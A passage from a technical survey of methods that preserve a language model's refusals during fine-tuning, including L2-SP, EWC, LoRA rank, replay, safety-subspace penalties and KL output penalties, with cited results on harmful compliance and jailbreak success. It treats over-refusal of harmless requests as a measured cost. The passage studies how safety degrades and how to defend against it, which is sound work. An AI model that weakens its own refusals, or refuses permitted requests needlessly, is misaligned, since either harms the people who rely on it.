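The shared weight works poorly here because the reference is much further from the truth in one direction than in the other. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) study ridge regression when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. If the true coefficients are random and equally large on average in every direction, the best penalty does not depend on the test distribution. It is σ²/(nC), the same form as in the formula from Dar and colleagues, with C now the average squared size of a coefficient. Patil and colleagues shrink toward zero, but the result carries over to a reference if C measures the squared distance from it. If that distance were equal on average in every direction, a developer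 could tune the anchor on support tickets and get the best strength for refusals too.

Developers anchor to an aligned reference because they think it is closer to right about refusals than about the new task. If they are right, the reference doesn't meet the condition of being equally far from right on all inputs, and the best strength generally depends on which inputs matter.

The best penalty can fall when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Patil and colleagues also ran ridge regression on images of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty fell from 1.03 to 0.48 when they removed one digit, to zero when they removed two, and to −0.48 when they removed three. (A negative penalty pushes the coefficients away from the centre.) So a difference between task inputs and value inputs justifies a stronger anchor only if we also believe that the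 reference is more reliable on the value inputs.

Tuning can also use the other inputs directly. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) compares tuning a regulariser on the training distribution with tuning it on the shifted test distribution. Regularisation tuned on the test distribution behaved much as it does without a shift. For a language model, tuning this way would mean measuring alignment loss on harmful requests while choosing the strength. Even so, a shared strength can only reach the compromises in the table above.

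### A separate strength for each direction

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, work out what the separate strengths should be when a model learns several linear regression tasks in sequence and can't keep the old data. For task t, with n_t examples, it minimises

(1/n_t)‖X_t θ − y_t‖² + (θ − θ_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (θ − θ_{t−1}).

Here θ_{t−1} holds the weights from the previous task, and the matrix H_t sets the strength of the pull in each direction. An ordinary penalty has H_t = λI, with the same strength everywhere. When the tasks' inputs vary along the same set of directions, the best strength in direction j is

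λ_j = (σ²/e_j + γ_j1 n_1 + … + γ_j,t−1 n_{t−1}) / n_t,

where γ_ji is the variance of task i's inputs along that direction and e_j is the squared error before the first task. The pull should be strong where the old data determined the answer well and weak where they did not. With these strengths, the final error is slightly lower than that of ordinary least squares on all the data at once. The input covariance in linear regression is also the Fisher information, so the result supports penalties that weight each parameter by that quantity.

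Zhao and colleagues illustrate the need for a matrix with two tasks and two coefficients. The first task's inputs have covariance diag(1, ε) and the second's have diag(ε, 1), with ε small, so each task measures one coefficient well and the other badly. For a numerical case, let the noise variance and both true coefficients be 1, and let ε = 0.0001. The first task has a million examples and the second has 10,000. Their formula gives a strength of 100 for the first coefficient and 0.01 for the second, while the best single strength is about 0.035. The errors after the second task, in millionths, are:

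| Penalty in the second task | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate strengths | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Best single strength | 9 | 105 | 114 |

The total error is only 14% higher with a single strength, which a developer might reasonably accept. But the error in the first coefficient, which the model had already learned almost perfectly, is nine times as large. If that coefficient governed refusals, a developer who looked only at the total would miss most of the damage.

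Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the total error in this example can be worse by any factor under a single strength. Their proof doesn't support this, because it relies on cases such as n_1 = 10,000, n_2 = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, where their formula gives a total error of 11.0 millionths with no penalty in the second task and 10.1 millionths with the best matrix. By the same formula, if the developer tunes the single strength for each task, the total error in this example is never more than four times the matrix's, although the error in an individual coefficient can be worse by any factor.

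In another setting, the gap in total error can be unlimited. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) considers a task that requires changing only a few coefficients and has fewer examples than coefficients. Many solutions then fit the data, and a uniform penalty favours one that spreads the change over all the coefficients. A penalty that is loose on the few coefficients that should change and tight on the rest can recover the true coefficients almost exactly when there is no noise, so the ratio of the two errors has no limit. However, setting this penalty requires knowing in advance which coefficients should change, and a developer rarely knows that.

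Karpel and Soudry prove that, among penalties that set a separate strength for each coefficient, using the same strength for all of them is optimal only if every coefficient is equally far from its starting value. They tested this on digit images with artificial targets. The best separate strengths clearly beat the best uniform strength when only 100 coefficients had to change, but the uniform penalty was best when all the coefficients had to change equally.

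Zhao and colleagues also found the gap over longer sequences, in simulations with 20 tasks, 200 coefficients and 150 examples per task. When the input variances differed between tasks, the error under a single strength stayed roughly constant as tasks accumulated. With a matrix built from the old tasks' covariances instead, the error kept falling toward that of training on all the data together.

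### The assumption of one shared truth

Zhao and colleagues assume that a single set of weights is exactly right for every task. Under this assumption, old and new data never truly conflict, and forgetting is purely an estimation problem. They acknowledge that if the correct weights differ a little between tasks, their results may hold with an extra error term, and that if the weights differ a lot, continual learning may not work at all.

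The assumption may be reasonable for an aligned model, since some evidence suggests that good general performance and reliable refusals can coexist close to the fine-tuned weights. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had broken refusals, Guo and colleagues reduced harmful compliance to 0% by training on 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general benchmarks were mostly stable during the repair, although one model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test. However, a model that refused too much would also score 0% on harmful compliance, and tests of knowledge and reading would not necessarily reveal the problem.

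Karpel and Soudry relax the assumption in part of their work by letting each task's true weights vary at random around a common mean. For a sequence of T tasks with a fixed number of gradient steps each, the best step size shrinks roughly as ln T/T, so the model should move less on every task when the sequence is long. But they measure success by average error over all the tasks. If one of those tasks were refusing dangerous requests, it would count no more than any other, however serious its failures. The right amount of movement again depends on which tasks the developer measures error on. When the true weights instead swing back and forth and only tasks like the latest one count, the best step size does not shrink to zero.

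### Four bounds for language models

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, leave linear regression behind and prove four theorems about fine-tuning in general. They study two forms of protection:

- A *data constraint* adds examples of safe behaviour and minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on those examples.
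- A *parameter constraint* needs no safety data. It minimises the task loss while keeping the weights within a distance r of the reference.

For each method, the analysis bounds a safety gap and a capability gap. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest possible loss on that data, and the capability gap is the same difference for the task data.

| Method | Upper bound on the safety gap | Upper bound on the capability gap |
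|---|---|---|
| Data constraint | A term of order 1/λ, plus terms for differences between the safety data used and the original alignment data | λ Σ D(x) KL(safe answers ‖ task answers), summed over prompts x that occur in both datasets |
| Parameter constraint | The reference's own gap + Lr | The reference's own gap − ‖g‖²/(2M) |

The first theorem covers the case where a developer no longer has the original alignment data and uses a substitute. Raising λ anchors the model more strongly on the substitute data, but it shrinks only the 1/λ term, not the terms for mismatched prompts and mismatched answers.

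In the second theorem, D(x) is prompt x's share of the safety data. The bound grows when the same prompts appear in both datasets with different answers, because the model can't give both answers. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for every λ, so safety doesn't reduce capability.

That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a single set of weights can give the task's answers on task prompts and the safe answers everywhere else. The proof compares the trained model with this hybrid, which in effect gives A and B separate weights. The theorem therefore leaves out spillover between different prompts, which is how benign data damage refusals.

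The third theorem bounds how much the safety loss can increase when the weights stay within a radius r of the reference. L limits how fast that loss can change within the radius. Halving r at least halves the extra loss the bound allows. If L is large because refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, even a small radius guarantees little. The bound also includes the reference's own safety gap, so at r = 0 the model still has the reference's flaws.

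In the fourth theorem, g is the gradient of the task loss at the reference, and M bounds how quickly that gradient changes. When the gradient is steep, a small movement can reduce the task loss a lot. The proof calculates the improvement from one step of length ‖g‖/M, so the radius r must be at least that large. For a smaller radius, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only r‖g‖ − Mr²/2, which vanishes as r approaches zero. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover very tight anchors, where blunted learning is the main concern.

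### The Llama-2-7B comparison

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated the result as the aligned model. They then fine-tuned it with rank-16 LoRA on general instructions, code edits or reasoning problems, varying the penalty strength.

With the data constraint, the quality of the substitute data mattered at every positive strength. Of two substitutes with identical prompts, the one with GPT-4 answers preserved the original behaviour better than the one with answers from an older OpenAI model. Orca itself worked best. Code edits had the smallest capability gap, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small overlap between code prompts and Orca's general prompts. This fits the second theorem only loosely, since the theorem counts identical prompts and the experiment compares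 topics.

The parameter constraint adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the task loss. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to its original behaviour, consistent with the third theorem, but the constraint also limited capability more than the data constraint did. The two-direction example has the same pattern. A uniform pull on the weights limits useful changes along with harmful ones, while safety examples provide evidence about which behaviour to keep and leave the weights free to change where that behaviour is unaffected.

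The experiment is weak evidence about values, though, and is better read as a comparison of two ways to preserve general behaviour in one older model. The "safety" data were ordinary instructions for summarising, reasoning and similar tasks, and the measure was loss on those instructions. The reported results don't include how often the model refused harmful requests.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measures both harmfulness and accuracy when comparing ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant designed to preserve safety. It uses four datasets and selects checkpoints by their validation accuracy on the task. SafeLoRA made both Llama models safer but consistently less accurate. Results for the Qwen models were mixed, and on one science dataset SafeLoRA made Qwen-8B both less safe and less accurate than ordinary LoRA did. So a method designed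 to preserve safety can reduce how well real models learn a task, sometimes without making them safer.

### What an upper bound leaves open

All four theorems set ceilings. A ceiling of 5 on the safety gap is compatible with an actual gap of 5 or of 0.1, and a ceiling that rises with λ doesn't prove that the gap rises. The ceilings also can't be used to rank the two methods, because the method with the higher ceiling might perform better in every real case. The only evidence that the parameter constraint reduces capability more comes from the experiment.

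To prove that a trade-off is fundamental, one must show that any method that gains a given amount of capability loses at least a given amount of safety. The theorems don't show this, despite the paper's title. In the two-direction example, the shared weight creates the conflict. Separate weights give A its lowest possible error and B an error of zero, so no trade-off is necessary.

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on how fast alignment loss grows early in training, but the bound applies to training without an anchor. A developer therefore can't use it to determine how much capability they must give up for a given amount of protection.

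There is a more complete answer for linear regression. In *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) derive an upper bound on the error after pretraining and fine-tuning, split it into bias and variance, and prove a nearly matching lower bound. Because the bounds are close, they can compare methods and calculate how much data from one distribution is needed to replace data from another. For a large class of problems, on the order of N² examples from a different input distribution are enough to match N examples from the target distribution. If that held for refusals, a few relevant safety examples could help as much as a great many support tickets. But Wu and colleagues also assume that the same weights are best for both distributions.

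### Does the reference have to be right?

Setting Δ² = 0 for B in the two-direction example treats the reference's values as the truth that training should recover. Springer and colleagues make a similar assumption but say it is stronger than their results need. Chen and colleagues allow for a flawed reference in their theorems, but in their experiment they use the aligned model's loss as the lowest possible loss, which makes the reference's gap zero by definition.

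A strong anchor on B can be justified by something weaker. Suppose the reference is off by d, and training moves it by a systematic shift s plus noise of variance v. If the anchor lets through a fraction u = 1 − w of the movement, the expected squared error is

d² + 2u·d·s + u²(s² + v).

If the shift is as likely to increase the reference's error as to reduce it, the middle term averages zero. Full anchoring (u = 0) is then still the best choice even though the reference is wrong, because the task data contain no information about how it is wrong.

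The case for full anchoring fails when the shift tends to correct a fault in the reference. For example, a reference may refuse too many harmless requests, so that ordinary instruction data push it in a useful direction. With d = 1, s = −1 and v = 1, the error is lowest at u = 0.5, and a full anchor would keep needless refusals that half a correction would remove. The same data could still damage refusals of dangerous requests, so the best strength may differ even between behaviours that both count as values.

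The two parameters also differ in how their correct values are determined. The correct value of A is the one that would minimise the task loss with unlimited data, so collecting more data brings the estimate closer to it. More support tickets would not reveal the correct value of B, because it depends on which requests someone decides the model should refuse. A hospital and a children's game might decide differently about a question on drug doses. Setting Δ² = 0 is therefore a decision to accept the reference's answer for this deployment.

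The weight given to B's error is also a choice, and a single number for B can hide large differences between prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much the loss on each safety example has increased relative to the reference, and points out that a limit on the average increase allows severe failures on a few prompts. For example, an average increase of 0.05 over 1,000 prompts could mean that the loss is unchanged on 990 of them and has risen by 5 on each of the other 10. On those 10, the probability of the safe answer would have fallen by a factor of about 150.

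## Penalising distance in the weights

The simplest penalty on distance in weight space treats every weight equally, but a few weights or directions may matter far more to refusals than the rest. Most later methods try to find those directions and constrain only those.

### L2-SP

In fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls the model's weights toward zero and so away from the reference. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pulled them toward their starting values instead. This is the parameter penalty from the first section, L_task(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which they called L2-SP, for "starting point".

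One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is then

θ ← θ − η∇L_task(θ) − 2ηλ(θ − θ₀).

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the last term shrinks the distance from θ₀ by 0.1% at every step. If the task gradient were zero, about 37% of the distance would remain after 1,000 steps. Normally it isn't zero, and the weights settle where the task gradient balances the pull towards θ₀.

The method has to store a frozen copy of θ₀, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. The extra arithmetic is negligible; Li and colleagues reported that it took under 1% of a training step for ResNet-101, an image classifier. A newly added output layer has no corresponding weights in θ₀, so they applied ordinary weight decay to it.

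They trained the classifier on a large collection of images, fine-tuned it on a smaller one, and then measured how much accuracy it had lost on the original collection. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Loss on old task, weight decay | Loss on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
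| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The gain on the object task halved when the number of images doubled, as the bias-variance theory predicts. The penalty also prevented most of the forgetting, which is more surprising because Li and colleagues tuned λ only for the new task. In the two-direction example of the previous section, the best penalty strength for the task prevented less than a fifth of the damage.

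The difference probably has two causes. The baseline pulled the weights toward zero and therefore away from the reference, so part of the benefit came from removing that pull. The old and new tasks also relied on many of the same visual features, so keeping those features helped with both. An aligned model's refusal to help a bank robber probably has less in common with a fine-tuning task such as answering support tickets.

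### Equal distances, unequal damage

For a small movement Δ = θ − θ₀, the alignment loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the matrix of *Fisher information*. Each diagonal entry estimates how much the model's outputs change when one weight moves, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights act together.

If refusals in a model with a million weights depend on only ten of them, each with a Fisher value of 100, moving the model a distance of 0.1 in a random direction produces an expected alignment loss of 0.000005. Moving it the same distance along one of those ten weights produces a loss of 0.5, which is 100,000 times as large. L2-SP penalises both movements equally, so a coefficient high enough to prevent the harmful one would also block nearly every harmless change of that size, including the ones the task needs. The parameter-constraint theorem of Chen and colleagues has the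 same limitation, since its guarantee depends on the most sensitive direction within the permitted radius.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own strength. To protect refusals, a developer runs the frozen reference on a set of safety prompts and samples an answer y to each prompt x. For every weight, the developer then calculates how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with the weight, squares the result and averages over prompts:

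F_i = average of ( ∂ log π_θ₀(y | x) / ∂θ_i )².

Fine-tuning then minimises

L_task(θ) + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)².

Many papers write λ/2 instead of λ. The larger a weight's Fisher value F_i, the more tightly the penalty holds it to its starting value, so a weight with F_i near zero can move freely. After calculating the Fisher values, the developer no longer needs the safety prompts, but must store each weight's starting value and Fisher value.

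The formula resembles the optimal penalty strengths that Zhao and colleagues derived for linear regression, where the penalty is stronger in directions that the old data determined better. In a language model, the formula differs from that optimum because it relies on several approximations.

Many implementations use the answers in the safety dataset instead of sampling. This takes less compute, but it measures something different unless the reference would have given those answers as often as they appear in the dataset.

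Fisher information also measures sensitivity only at the reference, so it can underestimate the effect of fine-tuning a confident model. Suppose a single weight z sets the probability of refusal to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its Fisher value is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 when the reference refuses with probability 0.99. If fine-tuning lowers z until the probability is 0.60, the Fisher formula estimates an alignment loss of 0.09. This is about a fifth of the true KL divergence of 0.46, calculated in the first section, because sensitivity rises as the model becomes less certain.

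### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which amounts to assuming that no two weights affect the output in related ways.

If two weights have Fisher values of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, changing either one has nearly the same effect on the model. When both increase by 1, the full formula gives an alignment loss of 1.9. When one increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1, their effects nearly cancel and the loss is 0.1. The diagonal formula gives 1 in both cases, so it underestimates the loss from the dangerous movement by almost half and overestimates the loss from the harmless one tenfold. The error can grow with the number of weights involved. If a thousand weights have identical effects and move together, the diagonal formula underestimates the loss by a factor of a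 thousand.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found limited benefit from protecting individual weights. They froze the weights most relevant to safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, which is equivalent to penalising changes to them infinitely, and then trained the rest on a new task. They measured the average success rate of plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals).

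| What they froze | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of coefficients in new coordinates | 14.7% |

The method in the last row records the inputs to each layer while the model processes safety examples. It finds the main directions in which those inputs vary, rewrites the layer's weight matrix in terms of those directions, and freezes the coefficients with the largest safety gradients. Freezing a tenth of the coefficients worked better than freezing half of the original weights.

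The advantage was much smaller in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attack success was 20.8% without protection, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with them frozen in the new ones. Using the new coordinates also lowered accuracy on maths problems by another 1.4 points. Ignoring how weights work together is an error, but how much it matters depends on the model.

### Low LoRA rank as an anchor

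LoRA's update BA is zero at the start of training, so every LoRA run begins at the reference. A low rank limits the number of independent patterns of change in the update, but not their size. A rank-1 update can move a matrix any distance, including along its most sensitive direction.

In the simple case where every entry of a matrix matters equally to the task and full fine-tuning would change the matrix by D, L2-SP shrinks all of D by the same fraction. The best rank-r update instead keeps the r largest patterns in D at full size and discards the rest. If D consists of 100 patterns of equal size, rank 16 keeps 16% of the squared change, and the model may fail to learn the task. If a single pattern dominates, even rank 1 keeps most of the change, so a low rank does not protect refusals if that pattern also weakens them.

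Weight decay has a different effect here, because pulling A and B toward zero moves the model back toward the reference. The pull is often tiny. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 updates with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.00005. If they used AdamW, the usual optimiser, the decay would have shrunk the update by at most 1.5% over 3,000 steps. After training on maths problems, their model complied with 66% of harmful requests.

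Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report a worse failure at the same rank in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained Granite Guardian, an IBM model built to screen requests for harm, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero. Its responses were neither refusals nor compliant answers, so the training seems to have broken its ability to screen requests.

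Rank-64 LoRA did somewhat better than full fine-tuning in one of the two models that Springer and colleagues tested. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked out as dangerous to safety. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.11 to only 1.18 with LoRA but to 3.70 with full fine-tuning, even though LoRA made three passes over the data and full fine-tuning made one. On explicitly harmful examples, LoRA produced the more harmful model, scoring 4.89 against 4.51 for full fine-tuning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods were close on most datasets.

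These comparisons measured harmfulness but not how well the models learned their tasks, and neither group varied the rank, so they don't show how much learning a developer gives up for each reduction in forgetting. At most they suggest that LoRA can reduce damage from benign data in some models, and that a low rank can't be relied on to prevent it.

### Continual-learning methods compared

Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of safety as a continual-learning problem, with safety as the first task. They used 10,000 examples to train base models to be safe. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned each model on maths problems, film-review sentiment or Python code, using rank-8 LoRA throughout.

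They compared EWC with five other methods:

- *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last hidden layer, measured on the user's data.
- *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) keeps some safety prompts and penalises changes in the model's raw output scores on them.
- A-GEM also keeps safety examples, and removes the part of a task update that would increase the loss on them.
- Refresh Learning replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.
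- MagMax merges models after training by taking, for each weight, the larger of the changes made by safety training and task training.

For Llama-2-7B and benign data, each cell gives the rate of harmful compliance followed by the task score, both in percent.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
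| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

EWC looks too weak on maths and too strong on code. On maths it prevented only a third of the harmful compliance and barely affected the task score, so a larger λ might have helped. On code it prevented most of the harm but lost more than half of the task score. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task. If those settings included λ, the results reflect the drawbacks of reusing one strength more than EWC's best performance. They don't report results for a range of strengths, which would show how well EWC performs when λ is tuned for each task.

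The three methods that replay safety examples did best, but they could use 250 safety examples during training on maths or sentiment and 500 on code, while EWC had only the Fisher values. Fewer examples may be enough. On maths data containing some harmful examples, cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training data with harmful examples. Harmful compliance was 77% to 87% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% to 5.9% with DER. With A-GEM, it rose from below 2% on benign data to between 6.8% and 16.6%. The team did not run EWC or MagMax on the poisoned data, so the results don't show whether a weight penalty can withstand it.

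LwF's harmful compliance rate after training on the poisoned data matched its rate after training on benign data to one decimal place on all three tasks. That would be an unlikely coincidence for separately trained models and may be a reporting error. With 20% harmful data in the maths set, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. But after training on the poisoned maths data, DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

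The same kind of distance penalty can stop one model from learning and fail to make another safer. Kim and colleagues tested Lisa, which alternates between safety training and task training and penalises the distance between the two sets of weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Lisa cut attack success from 20.8% to 10.0%, but maths accuracy fell from 41.2% to 14.4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised maths accuracy from 67.3% to 70.9% but did not improve safety, which ordinary fine-tuning had hardly damaged.

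### Penalties confined to safety directions

If refusals depend on a limited set of directions, a penalty could act there and leave the rest of the model free. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) propose in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, splits the LoRA update into a part ΔW_A that lies in sensitive directions and a remainder ΔW_T. It then minimises

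L_task + λ_A‖F^(1/2)ΔW_A‖² + λ_T‖H^(1/2)ΔW_T‖²,

plus a term that discourages overlap between the two parts. H is an optional set of weights for the remainder.

In Das and colleagues' two-direction illustration, the sensitive direction has a Fisher value of 9 and the other a value of 1, so the same movement is penalised nine times as heavily in the first. On their own test of 10,000 safe and unsafe prompts, they report that the method reduced loss of alignment by "up to 50%", the best case for one Llama 3 model, with little effect on task performance. They calculate the Fisher values from the task loss instead of a safety loss. These values identify directions that matter to the new task, and penalising movement there could obstruct learning without protecting refusals. They checked that movement along these directions damages refusals, but calculating the values on safety data would find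 such directions more directly.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use harmful prompts to choose the directions. They record the inputs X that certain layers receive while the aligned model refuses these prompts. They keep only the part of each weight update ΔW for which ΔW·X is approximately zero, so the layer's response to those inputs barely changes. A separate penalty, with its own λ, discourages changes to internal features associated with refusal.

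Averaged over three benign tasks, the harmfulness rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 9.8% with their method, and task accuracy rose slightly, from 87.2% to 87.8%. Results were similar for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but Mistral-7B still had a harmfulness rate of 24.2%. The protection also weakened as the learning rate increased, with harmfulness rising from 35% to 68%, although ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

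Peng and colleagues argue that constraining weights alone can never be enough, because a layer's inputs may change even when its own weights do not. For a fixed prompt, however, those inputs can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so the argument applies to methods that constrain only some layers, as theirs does, and not to a penalty on every layer's weights. In their tests, the weight constraint alone beat most rival methods, and adding the feature penalty improved the results further.

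Hossain and colleagues penalise movement of the model's internal activations along 32 directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and they vary the penalty's strength, λ, during training. Every 20 steps, they compare the task gradient with the safety gradient, then raise λ if the two conflict and lower it if they agree. Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered from zero to 75% (15 of 20 prompts), which is encouraging, but the test is very small. Their "Fisher" weights are average squared activations, which measure how active a direction is, not how strongly the output depends on it.

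All these methods assume that safety directions are reasonably separate from the ones a task needs. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes this. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the paper, the directions tied to safety overlap substantially with those tied to usefulness, in both weights and activations. Where they overlap, a narrower penalty still involves a trade-off between protecting refusals and letting the model learn the task.

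### The curvature objection

Springer and colleagues raise a more basic objection: as the first section described, training can turn toward sensitive directions that it misses at the start. Besides assuming a correct reference, their theory requires three things:

- Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.
- The first task gradient almost entirely misses those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss bends later steps into them by at least some amount γ.

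A small example shows the mechanism. Let weight a govern the task and weight b govern refusals. Both start at zero, where refusals are exactly right, and the task loss is

½(a − 1)² + ½ab + ½b².

At the start, the gradient with respect to b is zero, so the first step changes only a. Once a is positive, the gradient with respect to b is positive too, so training pushes b below zero. Early in training, a is approximately t and b is approximately −t²/4. Since the damage to refusals depends on b², it grows as t⁴.

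The table uses the same example to compare different anchors, giving the end point of training and the total fall in task loss for each.

| Anchor | Final a | Final b | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| L2-SP, λ = 4.5 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on b only, λ = 4.5 | 1.03 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| Remove b from every step | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

L2-SP protects refusals but prevents most of the learning. Penalising only b allows most of the learning, and the penalty still works when the task loss is curved, because the pull on b strengthens as b moves away from zero. Removing b from every step keeps it at zero regardless of the curvature.

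Springer and colleagues conclude that methods which project updates away from sensitive directions give only temporary protection, although their proof covers only training with no anchor. Curvature in the task loss can push a model into those directions if the method checks only the first step, but not if it removes a fixed set of directions from every step. That kind of protection fails only if the sensitive directions change as the model moves, or if the developer identified them badly in the first place.

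Sensitive directions probably change. Springer and colleagues bound how far these directions can rotate, and the bound grows in proportion to the distance from the reference. They did not measure the rotation in a language model. They also did not measure γ, because calculating it takes too much computation, so nobody knows how often ordinary fine-tuning meets their third condition.

Their evidence for the first condition is also weaker than it looks. They estimated sensitivity from 100 safe answers in a space reduced to 4,096 dimensions. A Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients can show nonzero sensitivity in at most 100 directions, so the estimate was bound to look somewhat concentrated. The steep decline in sensitivity within those 100 directions is more informative.

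The printed proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on alignment loss is a term that grows as t⁴, minus an error term that may be as large as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The two-weight example still shows that the mechanism is sound, but the proof doesn't establish that safety damage is inevitable in general.

Fixed directions have worked better than the strong form of the objection would suggest. Kim and colleagues calculated their coordinates once, before fine-tuning, and kept them for three passes over the data. Attack success in Llama-2-13B-Chat was 1.4%, compared with 10.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and maths accuracy was 3.6 points higher. But Peng and colleagues saw a decline at high learning rates, which is consistent with the model having moved too far for its original safety directions to remain accurate. The decline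 could have other causes, since they constrained only some of the layers.

Recalculating the directions during training might help, but it would measure the sensitivities of a model that may already have drifted. The rotation bound suggests the simpler precaution of combining a strong penalty on movement along the safety directions with a weak penalty on all other movement. The weak penalty would keep the model in the region where the original directions still apply. AlignGuard-LoRA's λ_T term is already such a penalty, although Das and colleagues added it to stabilise task learning.

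## Penalising changes in the model's outputs

A penalty on the outputs compares the probabilities that the reference and the adapted model give on the same text, and adds to the loss when they differ. Unlike a penalty on the weights, it doesn't require knowing which weights matter to refusals. For small weight changes, it has the same effect as a weight penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix, so it can account for weights that act together without storing the matrix. It also measures the divergence at every step, so it captures how the outputs become more sensitive to weight changes as a confident model becomes less certain.

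The weakness is coverage. The penalty directly controls behaviour only on the text where the developer measures it.

### Two forward passes

Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimises

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ] + λ E[ Σ_t KL_t ].

Here y_<t is the part of the given answer that comes before token t, and KL_t compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token at that point. With LoRA, a training step goes as follows:

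1. Run the model on a batch of examples with the adapter on, and calculate the ordinary loss on the given answers.
2. Switch the adapter off, which leaves the frozen weights of the reference, and run the same text again.
3. Calculate the KL divergence at each position of the answer and multiply it by λ.
4. Add the two terms and update the adapter, treating the reference's probabilities as fixed.

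Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use this method and describe the overhead as negligible. The overhead can be larger without an adapter. Elcock and colleagues trained every weight, so they had to keep a second, frozen copy of the model. They also cut the number of examples each processor handled at once from four to one, to make room for probabilities over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 2,000-token example produces 300 million probabilities in each pass.

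At the first step, the fine-tuned model and its reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty affects training only after the fine-tuned model has moved away from the reference.

### What each direction of the penalty allows

To see what the penalty does to an answer, suppose that training could set every next-token probability freely, without affecting any other. At one position, let d(i) be the share of the data in which token i comes next, r(i) the reference's probability for it and p(i) the adapted model's. With KL(reference ‖ adapted), the loss is

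−Σ d(i) ln p(i) + λ Σ r(i) ln( r(i)/p(i) ).

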